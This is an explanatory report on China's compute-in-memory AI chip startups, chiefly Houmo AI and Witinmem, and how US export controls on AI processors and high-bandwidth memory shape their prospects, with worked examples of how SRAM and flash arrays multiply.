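# China's compute-in-memory chip startups and the US export controls

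## Why memory limits AI chips and what the export controls restrict

Storage-compute integration (in Chinese, *cunsuan yiti*) is a Chinese umbrella term for chip designs that either do arithmetic inside the memory or place the processor directly against it. Conventional computers keep memory and processor apart and move data back and forth between them. Several Chinese startups, including Houmo AI, Witinmem and Dongfang Suanxin, build integrated AI chips. Moving data takes up much of an AI model's running time, so a chip that moves less data might do useful work even with slower circuits. This matters more in China than elsewhere because the United States has restricted Chinese access to the fastest AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, and to the special memory those chips depend on since December 2024. The startups' backers, who include parts of the Chinese state,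 hope that integrated designs can work without much of the restricted technology.

### Why a processor waits for its memory

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Running the model means multiplying the weights, layer after layer, with other numbers that represent the text. A mid-sized model might have 70 billion weights, which fill 70 gigabytes at one byte each. The fast memory on a processor die, called SRAM (static random-access memory), typically holds between a few megabytes and a few hundred. The weights are therefore kept in separate chips of DRAM, the denser and slower memory that also serves as main memory in a laptop. The processor has to fetch them over a connection that can carry only a limited amount of data each second, called the memory bandwidth.

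The model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, in a stage called decode. Each token is part of the input to the next, so the model cannot start one before finishing the last. For every token, the processor has to fetch the model's active weights (the ones used for that token, which in some models are only a portion of the total) from DRAM again, because the die has no room to keep them. Each weight is used for only one multiplication and one addition, but a data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H200 could do several hundred operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. With a single user, almost all of the chip's arithmetic capacity is therefore idle, and doubling that capacity with the same memory would not generate tokens any faster.

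Reading the user's prompt uses the same weights as decode, the step that generates the reply, but fetches them from memory less often. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the processor can fetch each weight once and apply it to all of them. With a prompt of a few thousand tokens, the limit becomes arithmetic rather than memory. Training also does a lot of arithmetic with each fetched weight, because it runs large batches of text through the model together. But training chips must also store several times as much data as the weights alone, exchange results with thousands of other chips, and rewrite the weights at every step. A design that excels at decode may therefore be of little use for training.

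Data centres partly offset slow decode by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. This makes speed depend more on arithmetic and less on memory. However, the processor must also reread each conversation's stored record of earlier tokens at every step. Users cannot share these records, so long conversations still create heavy memory traffic. A laptop or robot usually has only one user, so it cannot spread each reading of the weights across several users, and decode reaches the memory limit almost immediately. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip also takes far more energy than multiplying it, which matters particularly on battery power. However, a device that serves one person only needs to write about as fast as that person reads.

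For a large data centre, the time processors spend waiting for data from memory is mostly a financial problem. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a leading data centre may hold 100,000 of them, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. No operator at that scale could accept processors that sit idle for most of the day.

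Chipmakers address the memory bottleneck with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies that sit beside the processor in the same package. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and can read 4.8 terabytes a second from it. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the world market, so a company building a conventional AI accelerator needs to buy from one of them or find another producer.

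### Three designs under one Chinese name

HBM widens the connection between memory and processor. Storage-compute integration is meant to shorten or eliminate the distance data travels between them, and engineers approach this in three quite different ways.

| Family | Where the arithmetic happens | What it saves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in SRAM arrays | In small circuits built into the fast memory on the processor die | Movement of data within the chip | SRAM is too small for a large model, so most weights still come from DRAM |
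| Arithmetic in flash or other non-volatile arrays | In the storage cells, usually by adding up electrical currents that stand for numbers | Movement of the weights, which stay in place even without power | Analog sums are imprecise, and the cells are slow to rewrite and wear out |
| Logic bonded to DRAM | In an ordinary processor die joined face to face with DRAM | Most of the distance to main memory | Heat, memory capacity and a demanding bonding process |

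Houmo AI built its business on SRAM arrays and Witinmem on flash, while Dongfang Suanxin is pursuing DRAM stacked with logic. Strictly speaking, only the SRAM and flash designs are compute-in-memory (CIM), because the array that holds the data also does the arithmetic. Logic bonded to DRAM is near-memory computing, since the two parts remain separate but sit very close together. Manufacturers usually attach them with hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper and allows far more connections per square millimetre than solder does.

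The Chinese term *cunsuan yiti* covers all three, which causes considerable confusion about what the chips can do. The claim that a storage-compute chip has "broken the memory wall" may be literally true of a flash chip that runs a small speech model in an earphone, because every weight is stored where the arithmetic happens. It is mostly false of an SRAM chip that runs a model with several billion weights. The array saves energy while it multiplies, but the weights still have to arrive from external DRAM for each token, and decode speed depends on that connection. Bonding logic to DRAM addresses this connection directly but doesn't change how the arithmetic is done.

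A flash array can work on an old production process, partly because its cells don't need to be tiny to be useful. This doesn't show that a bonded DRAM chip made on an old process can match an H200, since prompt processing and training would still require a great deal of ordinary arithmetic. Similarly, a high bandwidth figure for bonded DRAM doesn't show that a flash chip can hold a large model. Each type of chip also needs different things from its suppliers, so the export controls affect them at different points.

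### What Washington has restricted since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issues the controls. The bans reported in newspapers are usually licence requirements with a "presumption of denial", which means that a seller may apply for a licence but should expect a refusal.

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI processors such as Nvidia's A100. It also barred American firms from knowingly supplying almost anything to Chinese factories that made advanced logic or memory chips. CSIS describes the strategy as cutting off both the chips and the means of making alternatives, while American firms kept selling less advanced technology. Nvidia responded with modified models for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS revised the chip rule to cover those models and extended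 it to purchases made outside China by companies headquartered there.

Neither round of export controls put a country-wide restriction on memory chips. Chinese firms kept buying HBM in large quantities, and Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI accelerators, got most of its supply from Samsung. The gap also shaped Nvidia's next model for China, the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H20 had one-sixth of the H200's computing power. Yet it kept more than four-fifths of the H200's memory bandwidth, because the rules at the time were based on arithmetic performance. The H20 was therefore poor for training but rather good for decode.

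On 2 December 2024, BIS closed much of the gap by putting HBM under country-wide control. It applied the rule to Samsung and SK Hynix because both use American equipment in their factories. Chinese buyers could still get HBM2, the oldest generation still in question, but not for use in AI chips. Chinese designers of AI accelerators have therefore had no lawful way to buy HBM from the three big suppliers since then. The same package restricted tools for making HBM and DRAM and for advanced packaging, including the machines that cut vertical connections through a die, and added 140 organisations to the US trade blacklist. The equipment rules directly affect any plan to stack memory on logic inside China.

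In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. A separate rule that month required contract chipmakers to presume that a designer's advanced chip was controlled unless they could show otherwise. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April, and Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth. In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* dates the reversal of the H20 halt to about three months after it began.

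The next loosening of the controls was larger. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS issued a rule implementing the announcement in January 2026.

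The most recent action tightened the controls again, this time on rented computing. Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by leasing time in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as intended to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which is small for an AI data centre. Operators that already provide such customers with more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence.

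Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, lists other changes in the same rule. Exporters need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, although many American-owned buyers there are exempt. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. Contract chipmakers have fewer ways to overcome the presumption against a designer whom BIS has not approved, which matters to any Chinese startup that hopes to have an advanced chip made abroad.

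### What Chinese buyers can get in late 2026

On paper, the best American chips open to a Chinese company are Nvidia's H200 and its rough equivalent from AMD, the MI325X. The January 2026 rule moved chips of this class, which it defines by ceilings on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation exceeds those ceilings and remains unavailable. Every H200 includes HBM, so the United States now licenses finished products containing a grade of memory that it will not let Chinese chip designers buy separately.

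Under the conditions set out in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and that total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen its users, including remote ones, and no military or blacklisted party may have access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before each shipment. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, sending the chips to an American laboratory also exposes them to a 25 per cent import tariff. Sales through third countries, or to Chinese-owned firms located in them, remain under a presumption of denial.

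Even so, the policy could have given China a great deal of computing power. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that it would permit sales of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators the researchers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips more tightly than Washington has restricted their export. Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese regulators approved imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also purchase domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio, and cautioned companies against buying foreign chips they did not strictly need. The shipping record is consistent with that account. In mid-July the Commerce Department's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so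 far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that arrived there under licence presumably need only Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

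On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Those sales had come to 2.4 billion dollars in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At around 25,000 dollars a chip, that would pay for roughly 100,000 H200s, only a sixth of the number reported to be in the Hong Kong stockpile. Nvidia may not yet have counted the rest as sales, or the two sources may have overstated the stockpile.

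The exact number is unclear, but known deliveries of AI chips to mainland China are in the tens of thousands, a few per cent of what US policy was expected to allow. The obvious alternative was to rent chips in data centres abroad, but since 19 November this has also required a licence if the data centre is large.

A Chinese substitute for the H200 mostly has to compete with other Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series, because Beijing is holding the American product back. A startup could therefore sell well with a chip that falls far short of an H200. Those conditions could change quickly, since Chinese regulators can release the H200s in Hong Kong whenever they decide that the country's AI companies need them. Replacing the H200 may be harder. Tang and Tran report a general assessment that it still leads the Ascend chips in software, in the networking of large clusters and in performance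 per watt, though the gap narrows where engineers tune a Chinese system closely to its task.

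## Houmo AI and the case for running large models on local devices

Houmo AI makes chips for edge devices, which run AI models themselves instead of sending each request to a data centre. Its customers put the chips in laptops, companion robots, home storage drives and palm-sized office boxes. The founder and chief executive, Wu Qiang, worked at Intel, AMD, Facebook and the Chinese driving-chip firm Horizon Robotics before starting Houmo in late 2020. Chinese investors were then spending heavily on anyone who promised a domestic Nvidia, and friends urged Wu to build a graphics processor (GPU) too. He refused because he thought a GPU company would have an easier start but struggle to stand out later, he told the business magazine Huxiu in an interview that ITBear reprinted as *把“Token工厂”搬回家，是不是一场好生意* (2026). Houmo chose instead to do arithmetic inside SRAM arrays, which hardly anyone had then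 tried at high computing power.

In an earlier interview, KrASIA's *Beyond the cloud, Houmo.AI sees AI compute shifting to the edge* (2025), Wu predicts that 90 per cent of generative AI inference (running trained models) will eventually happen on local devices. The export controls concentrate on the chips and memory that large data centres need, so if most inference moved to ten-watt chips with ordinary DRAM, China could serve its users with far fewer H200s. But Wu's main reasons are cost, power and privacy, which would also apply in a country under no restrictions.

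### What a "free token factory" costs

A cloud service usually charges for every token, while the owner of a local device pays once for the hardware. Wu therefore calls such a device a "free token factory". The difference has grown with the spread of agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and can generate tokens all day. Wu gives the example of a companion robot. A manufacturer that sells a cheap robot with a cloud model loses money if the owner talks to it heavily, because the use would cost more than the sale brought in and Chinese customers are not used to paying subscriptions. A robot with a camera also raises privacy worries, which a local model reduces by keeping the pictures in the house.

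晓曦 (2026), in *端侧大模型成了刚需，芯片准备好了吗？*, an article for the technology outlet 36Kr, describes a Shenzhen company whose agent platform decides task by task whether to use a local or a cloud model. After some time in use, the platform was handling about 80 per cent of tasks locally. This supports the direction of Wu's claim, but it counts tasks, not computation. The fifth that went to the cloud presumably included the hardest work, and one long coding job can use more tokens than hundreds of short queries. It is also unclear what Wu's own figure of 90 per cent measures, since KrASIA applies it to inference, while 深响's *一颗AI芯片，为什么需要两次“点亮”？* (2026), from a business outlet also known as DeepEcho, applies it to data processing.

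"Free" here means that one more token costs the owner almost nothing, which is about right. A small box that draws 30 watts around the clock uses about 260 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs perhaps 130 yuan at Chinese household prices. The main expense is the hardware, and Wu's comparison leaves out that a data centre shares its chips among many users, while a box in a living room sits idle when its owner sleeps. Local inference may therefore use more silicon per token than cloud inference even when it saves the customer money. It makes most sense for owners who keep the device busy or cannot let their data leave the building.

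Wu's claims about the technology are more cautious than the slogan. Wu told Huxiu that Houmo's chips could in theory cut the cost of a token about tenfold, but that the company could not yet achieve this and was aiming for a several-fold reduction for now. Wu also expects most products to split their work between device and cloud, and doesn't think compute-in-memory will displace GPUs, which are more flexible and have far more software written for them.

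Larger companies are competing for the same market. Intel, Qualcomm and Apple already include small AI processors in their main laptop and phone chips, and Nvidia has brought its GPUs down to desktop machines. Wu argues in KrASIA that a built-in processor will do for light work but heavy users will want a separate one, much as people who play demanding games still buy separate graphics cards. 晓曦 sees an advantage in the start-ups having no old designs to protect, but lists their thin production experience and immature software as weaknesses. 晓曦 also expects the competition to depend on software once the chips become similarly efficient, which would favour Nvidia.

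### How an SRAM array multiplies

An SRAM cell stores one bit, usually with six transistors. A conventional processor uses these cells only for storage, so it has to read each weight out of the array and send it along wires to a multiplier elsewhere on the die. In digital SRAM compute-in-memory, designers put logic gates among or beside the cells and adders next to them, so the chip can multiply by a weight where it is stored.

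Designs differ, but the chip usually starts by writing the weights into the array, one bit per cell. It then sends in the inputs one bit position at a time. Each gate outputs 1 only if the stored bit and the incoming bit are both 1, so a weight counts in full when its input bit is 1 and as zero otherwise. An adder tree sums the weights that counted by adding numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one is left. Finally, the chip multiplies this sum by the place value of the input bit and adds the result to a running total.

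Suppose the array holds the weights 5, 3 and 6, and the inputs are 3, 6 and 5. The answer should be 5×3 + 3×6 + 6×5 = 63. In binary the inputs are 011, 110 and 101, so the array needs three steps:

| Step | Input bits for the three weights | Sum from the adder tree | Place value | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 | 16 |
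| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 4 | 36 |

The total is 11 + 16 + 36 = 63. The array never performs an ordinary multiplication, because multiplying by 1, 2 or 4 in binary only shifts the digits left. With 8-bit inputs the procedure takes eight steps, but a real array processes so many weights at once that this more than makes up for the slow delivery of each input.

The result is also exact. In 爱集微's *集微访谈Fabrizio Del Maffeo*, the head of Axelera AI, a European company with a similar digital design, contrasts the digital approach with the analog one. An analog chip turns the inputs into electrical signals, adds them and converts the result back into digits. Electrical noise disturbs the sum, so engineers have to tune the model and the chip to recover the lost accuracy. Digital arrays avoid the noise and the conversions but need all the adders.

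### What the array saves and what it cannot hold

The chip saves energy by reusing weights. Once a weight is in the array, the chip can multiply it by one input after another without fetching it again. This helps a great deal with reading a long prompt, because thousands of tokens can pass through the array before the next set of weights replaces the first. It also helps with image recognition, because a small vision model applies the same weights all over a picture.

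A large language model is too big to fit in compute-in-memory arrays on a single chip. *A 3nm … Fully-Digital Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Fujiwara, Mori and colleagues, 2024) describes an array from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that stores 3.78 megabits per square millimetre on one of the most advanced processes in the world. At that density, even a modest model with 7 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, would need about 7,400 square millimetres. The largest die that standard equipment can print is around 850 square millimetres, so the model would fill almost nine of them, with no room for anything else. A 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight would fill more than 170.

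The chip must therefore keep most of the weights in external DRAM and load them in portions. In *DCiROM*, Yu, Liao and colleagues identify this frequent reloading as the drawback of SRAM arrays. They use read-only memory instead, which is much denser but makes the stored weights hard to change. That is a serious limitation for a device whose owner may want a new model every few months.

Reloading weights is the biggest problem in decode. With one user, the chip uses each weight in the array for only one token before overwriting it, so it saves no energy through reuse and waits just as long for DRAM. Wu told Huxiu that in-memory computing beats near-memory computing because in many cases the data doesn't move. That is true for a small vision model and largely true for processing a long prompt, but mostly false for generating a chatbot's reply, the work Wu's token factory is named after.

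Houmo's current chip, the M50, can compute much faster than its memory can supply data. It can perform 160 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (160 TOPS at INT8) but read only 153.6 gigabytes a second from memory. That allows over 1,000 operations per byte read, while single-user decode needs about two. The equivalent figure for Nvidia's H200 is roughly 400, so the M50 has even more spare arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth.

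### How much efficiency the technique adds

According to Houmo's own comparison, reported by 深响, compute-in-memory reduced the area of the M50's AI core by about three-fifths and its power use to about one-fifth of a conventional version's. Both figures apply only to the core, which does the model's arithmetic. If the core previously used half of the chip's power, this reduction would lower the chip's total by 40 per cent, and the DRAM draws power too.

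The same article credits members of Houmo's core team with several papers at ISSCC, the leading conference on chip circuits, and with more than ten trial chips. It names none of the papers and gives no measurements from them, so the only available benchmark is other groups' published work. The usual measure is TOPS per watt. Peking University's *[ISSCC 2022] Compute-In-Memory Chip Goes Digital* (2022) describes a digital array on the old 28nm process that reached 27.38 TOPS per watt with 8-bit numbers. The 3nm array from Fujiwara and colleagues reached 32.5 with 12-bit numbers, which are harder to multiply. Another TSMC test chip, on 2nm, reached up to 234.4, according to highlights from the VLSI Symposium (2026), though such peak figures often depend on low-precision numbers and favourable operating conditions.

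Wu told KrASIA that compute-in-memory depends less on advanced process nodes, because moving less data saves energy without a newer process. The Peking University result partly supports this, since the array is very efficient even though 28nm is more than a decade old. But newer processes help compute-in-memory as well. A 12-bit multiplication involves 2.25 times as many single-bit products as an 8-bit one, so the 3nm array's 12-bit efficiency is roughly equivalent to 73 TOPS per watt at 8 bits. That is nearly three times the 28nm figure, and the 3nm array also stores more than three times as much per square millimetre. Different teams made the two arrays under different conditions, so the comparison is only approximate. A Chinese firm kept on an old node by the export controls would gain from compute-in-memory, but would lose much of that gain to a competitor using the same technique on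 a new node.

Results for an array also overstate the efficiency of the technique, because they leave out the rest of the chip. The whole M50 delivers about 16 TOPS per watt if it draws its typical 10 watts or so while running at its full 160 TOPS, though Houmo may not mean that the two figures apply together. The blogger ytyuted summarises a chart from ISSCC 2026 in which most compute-in-memory accelerators achieve between 10 and 100 TOPS per watt, and most conventional digital ones less than 10. The M50 would be near the bottom of the first group, which is respectable for a commercial product, since many of the others are laboratory chips that did not have to pass factory tests.

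### From a driving chip to the M50

Houmo's first product was the H30, a chip for driver-assistance systems. Wilson, in *Houmo.AI Claims To Have Created The First Chinese HPC AI Chip*, lists the H30 at 256 TOPS at 35 watts on a 12nm process, compared with 128 TOPS at the same power for Horizon's Journey 5 on 16nm. The two processes are closely related, so the design probably accounts for much of the difference. These are manufacturers' peak figures, but a twofold gain for the whole chip is plausible given the claimed fivefold gain for the core alone.

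The H30 still failed commercially. By 2023 Chinese carmakers were in a price war, some suppliers offered complete driver-assistance systems for as little as 1,000 yuan, and established firms had already signed up the main customers. Wu admitted to KrASIA that the chip was far more powerful than anyone needed, and therefore more expensive. Houmo abandoned a second driving chip midway through development and looked for other uses for its technology.

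In early 2024 Houmo turned to language models, reworking the H30 into the M30. It showed the M30 at China Mobile's stand at a trade fair in Barcelona, running a model with 6 billion weights from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. (AsianFin's *China's Houmo AI Debuts Edge AI Chip for Large Models at WAIC* gives the size as 60 billion, almost certainly an error, because both of Wu's interviews give 6 billion.) China Mobile, a Houmo shareholder, encouraged the move to language models.

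The M50 is the first chip that Houmo designed for language models from the start. Work began in early 2024, the design went to the factory in early 2025, and Houmo presented the chip in Shanghai that July. Volume production followed in February 2026. The M50 delivers 160 trillion operations a second (TOPS) at INT8 and 100 TOPS in BFP16, a format in which groups of numbers share a common scale. With BFP16, many models can run on the chip without first being converted to whole numbers. The M50 supports up to 48 gigabytes of memory. Its bandwidth of 153.6 gigabytes a second is roughly that of a good laptop and about a thirtieth of the H200's, so it needs no HBM. Houmo also sells the M50 on plug-in cards, the largest of which carries four chips.

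Turning a laboratory array into a product took several years of engineering. Wu told KrASIA that packing so much arithmetic into a small area can cause sudden surges of current, which make the voltage drop. Standard design software couldn't properly test the combined memory and logic, so Houmo wrote its own tools. It also developed a compiler that translates models from common frameworks such as PyTorch, so customers don't have to know what kind of chip they are using.

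The model sizes Houmo advertises for the M50 have grown, although the chip has not changed. The quoted upper limit was 70 billion weights at launch and 122 billion by October 2026. Even at four bits each, 122 billion weights take up 61 gigabytes, which exceeds the M50's maximum memory. Lenovo's P7, the machine usually cited for this figure, must therefore compress the model to about three bits per weight, keep part of it in other memory, or do both. 智东西's *后摩智能WAIC展出存算一体芯片M50，10W功耗实现160TOPS算力* (2026) lists the P7 at a total of 190 TOPS, 30 more than the M50 provides, which suggests that a second processor shares the work. Models of this size typically use only some of their weights for each token, and the P7 could not run them at a reasonable speed otherwise.

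| Chip | Status in late 2026 | What Houmo or the press has published | Process node |
|---|---|---|---|
| H30 | Abandoned market | 256 TOPS, 35W | 12nm |
| M30 | First chip aimed at language models, 2024 | Reworked H30; ran a 6-billion-weight model | Undisclosed, probably 12nm |
| M50 | In volume production since February 2026 | 160 TOPS at INT8, up to 48GB, 153.6 GB/s, about 10W | Undisclosed |
| A20 | In production, according to Houmo | Stacked memory; models of 3 to 30 billion weights; links of up to 16 chips | Undisclosed |
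| M6X | In development | Target of 3 to 6 times the M50's "overall capability" | Undisclosed |
| A30 | Planned | For mass-market consumer devices | Undisclosed |

Houmo has not disclosed the foundry for any of these chips, which is an important omission. If a Chinese factory makes the M50 on a 12nm or 14nm process, the chip is good evidence that this approach can work without advanced foreign manufacturing. If TSMC or Samsung makes it on a newer process, part of its efficiency comes from technology that the controls are meant to restrict, and Washington could threaten the supply.

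### Stacked memory and the A20

Houmo's newer designs address the M50's weak connection to DRAM. The company now describes two product lines, 2D CIM and 3D CIM. The 2D line, which includes the M50, prioritizes memory capacity. In the 3D line, Houmo stacks memory with a logic die that contains SRAM compute-in-memory arrays, giving the weights a much shorter and wider path to the arithmetic circuits. Such a chip combines compute-in-memory with near-memory computing. In *从芯出发向端而生*, an article for the state-run site Guangming Online, 母 (2026) adds that the 3D design can work with DRAM, flash or RRAM, a newer type of memory that stores data as electrical resistance.

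The A20 is the first chip in the 3D line. Houmo announced in October 2026 that it had entered production, according to *后摩智能披露存算一体芯片最新进展 M50已获得150多个产品定点* (窦, 2026), a report for Shanghai Securities News. Houmo also said that the A20's arithmetic circuits are busy 50 per cent more of the time than those of the previous generation, which would make sense if the earlier circuits had been waiting for memory. But neither article gives the A20's bandwidth, capacity or power, which would show how much the stacking achieved. It is also a little unclear whether the chip is in production, because 母 describes it as such but also lists it among products still in development. Perhaps the factory has started on the first wafers but customers have not yet received chips.

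The stated range of 3 to 30 billion weights is well below what Houmo advertises for the M50, so stacking seems to have reduced capacity. Linking up to 16 chips could make up for this, but that many would be impractical in a laptop. The M6X continues the 2D line. Houmo hopes it will multiply "overall capability" but has not defined the term. If the gain came mainly from faster arithmetic, the M6X would barely speed up a chatbot's replies.

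### Customers and money

By the end of August 2026, Houmo had more than 150 design wins for the M50 and was serving over 100 customers, according to figures Wu presented in October. A design win is a customer's decision to use the chip in a planned product. It usually follows technical tests and some engineering work by the customer, so it means more than an expression of interest. 150 is a lot for a chip that had been in volume production for only about six months.

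Several of the products already exist as physical devices. Lenovo's P7 is about the size of a power bank, weighs around 300 grams and draws at most 30 watts. China Great Wall, a state-owned computer maker, combined the M50 with a Chinese Phytium processor in the N90 Pro, a one-kilogram laptop that can run a 35-billion-weight model offline. The laptop is meant for government offices and other customers that want domestic technology and don't allow their data to leave the machine. Ugreen, which makes home storage drives, has developed one with Houmo that sorts family videos and controls household devices. The AI company SenseTime offers a box for neighbourhood offices and small firms. Outside China, the company Deepshard has a working prototype with an M50 and plans to launch it in early 2027.

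AsianFin lists China Mobile and Lenovo's venture arm among Houmo's shareholders, so two of the best-known customers are also investors. They may have invested because they knew the chip was good, but their stake also gives them a reason to try it that customers without one don't have. Great Wall's buyers often have to choose Chinese components, so its order is better evidence of how Houmo compares with other Chinese suppliers than of how the M50 compares with a Qualcomm chip.

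The published figures don't include chips shipped or revenue. Customers cancel some products after choosing a chip, and other products sell only a few hundred units. 晓曦 wrote in July that production orders were beginning to come through and that chips for edge devices have to cost tens of dollars. The published count of 150 design wins is compatible with very different revenues. If an M50 sells for 50 dollars, which is a guess, and each unit contains one chip, Houmo would take in 15 million dollars if each product sold 2,000 units and 750 million if each sold 100,000.

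Investors are evidently betting on the higher end. In November 2026 Houmo completed a funding round of several billion yuan, according to unnamed insiders cited in 东方财富网's *存算一体AI芯片企业后摩智能完成数十亿元B轮融资* (2026). The Chinese expression can mean about two to nine billion yuan, or very roughly 0.3 to 1.3 billion dollars. The report identifies the investors only as industrial companies, state funds, international investors and existing shareholders. Some of the enthusiasm is for edge AI in general. Nearly ten similar companies had raised money since September, according to 钛媒体's *后摩智能完成数十亿元B轮融资，M50芯片获150余产品定点*. Houmo intends to spend much of the money on delivering the M50 in larger numbers and most of the rest on the M6X and the next stacked chip.

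## Witinmem and the case for computing in flash and other non-volatile memory

Houmo's M50 has to fetch most of a large model's weights from DRAM for every token it generates. Witinmem, a Beijing startup whose Chinese name is 知存科技 (Zhicun), avoids this by keeping the weights permanently in flash memory and doing the arithmetic in the same cells. Flash, the memory in USB sticks and phones, is non-volatile, so it keeps its contents without power.

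The benefit is clearest in a device such as an earphone that waits all day for a spoken command. An SRAM chip loses its weights when the power goes off, so it must either draw current all the time or reload the weights whenever it wakes. A flash chip can switch off its array between sounds and start work as soon as the power returns.

Flash is also compact without an advanced manufacturing process. A single flash transistor can hold an 8-bit weight, which takes 48 transistors in an SRAM array. Anker, a Chinese electronics maker that puts a flash AI chip in its earphones, claims in a press release that flash designs take up about one-sixth the area of SRAM ones. The difference in area is presumably smaller than the 48-to-1 transistor ratio because the circuits around the array need space too.

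Such chips would suit a country that cannot buy HBM or use the best logic processes, if they could run large enough models. The ones on sale run models with a few million weights, but Houmo's customers want models with billions.

### How flash cells multiply

A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated layer that can trap electrons. The more electrons it traps, the less easily current flows through the cell. To store a weight, the chip adds or removes electrons until the cell has the right conductance, which is the current it passes per volt.

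The chip then turns each input number into a voltage and applies it to the matching cell. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell equals its conductance times the voltage, so the cell has multiplied the weight by the input. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up. At the end of the wire, an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures the total current and turns it into a number.

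Suppose the weights are 3 and 2 and the inputs are 2 and 1. The answer should be 3×2 + 2×1 = 8. Let one unit of weight be a conductance of 1 microsiemens (µS) and one unit of input be 0.1 volts, so that one unit of the answer is 0.1 microamperes (µA).

| Weight | Conductance | Input | Voltage | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 µS | 2 | 0.2 V | 0.6 µA |
| 2 | 2 µS | 1 | 0.1 V | 0.2 µA |
| Total on the shared wire | | | | 0.8 µA, which the ADC reads as 8 |

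A real column can add more than a hundred products at once, without the adders a digital array needs. To represent negative weights, designers commonly use a second cell and subtract its current.

Qiu, in *Challenges and Opportunities for Computing-in-Memory Chips*, describes a variation from Flash Billion, a Shanghai company where Qiu works. Its chip lets the shared wire settle at a voltage instead of measuring a current. That voltage is the average of the input voltages, weighted by conductance:

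V_out = (V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + …) / (G₁ + G₂ + …)

In the example it would be 0.8 / 5 = 0.16 volts. The total conductance doesn't change once the weights are in place, so multiplying by it recovers the sum.

### Why the answers are approximate

If the first cell slowly loses charge and its conductance drifts from 3 to 3.3 µS, the total current rises to 0.86 µA and the ADC reads 9 instead of 8. A drift half as large would give 0.83 µA, which the ADC still rounds to 8. Analog arrays can therefore tolerate small errors, but only by working in fairly coarse steps.

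Drift is one of many sources of error that Qiu lists. Flash cells follow Ohm's law only at low voltages, and they deviate most when a large input is multiplied by a small weight. The voltage falls along the wires, temperature changes the currents, and no two cells are identical. The errors accumulate from one layer of the model to the next. A factory can set the conductances more accurately, but this takes longer and so costs more.

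In one test that Qiu presents, a flash array performed a 256-point Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. The result had a correlation of 99.5 per cent with the correct one, which still means errors about a tenth as large as the typical variation in the output. Speech recognition can tolerate errors of this size, especially if engineers add similar noise during training. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last would tolerate them much less well.

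More precise analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) help only up to a point. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of current levels an ADC must distinguish, so a precise ADC can use up much of the energy and chip area that computing in the array saves.

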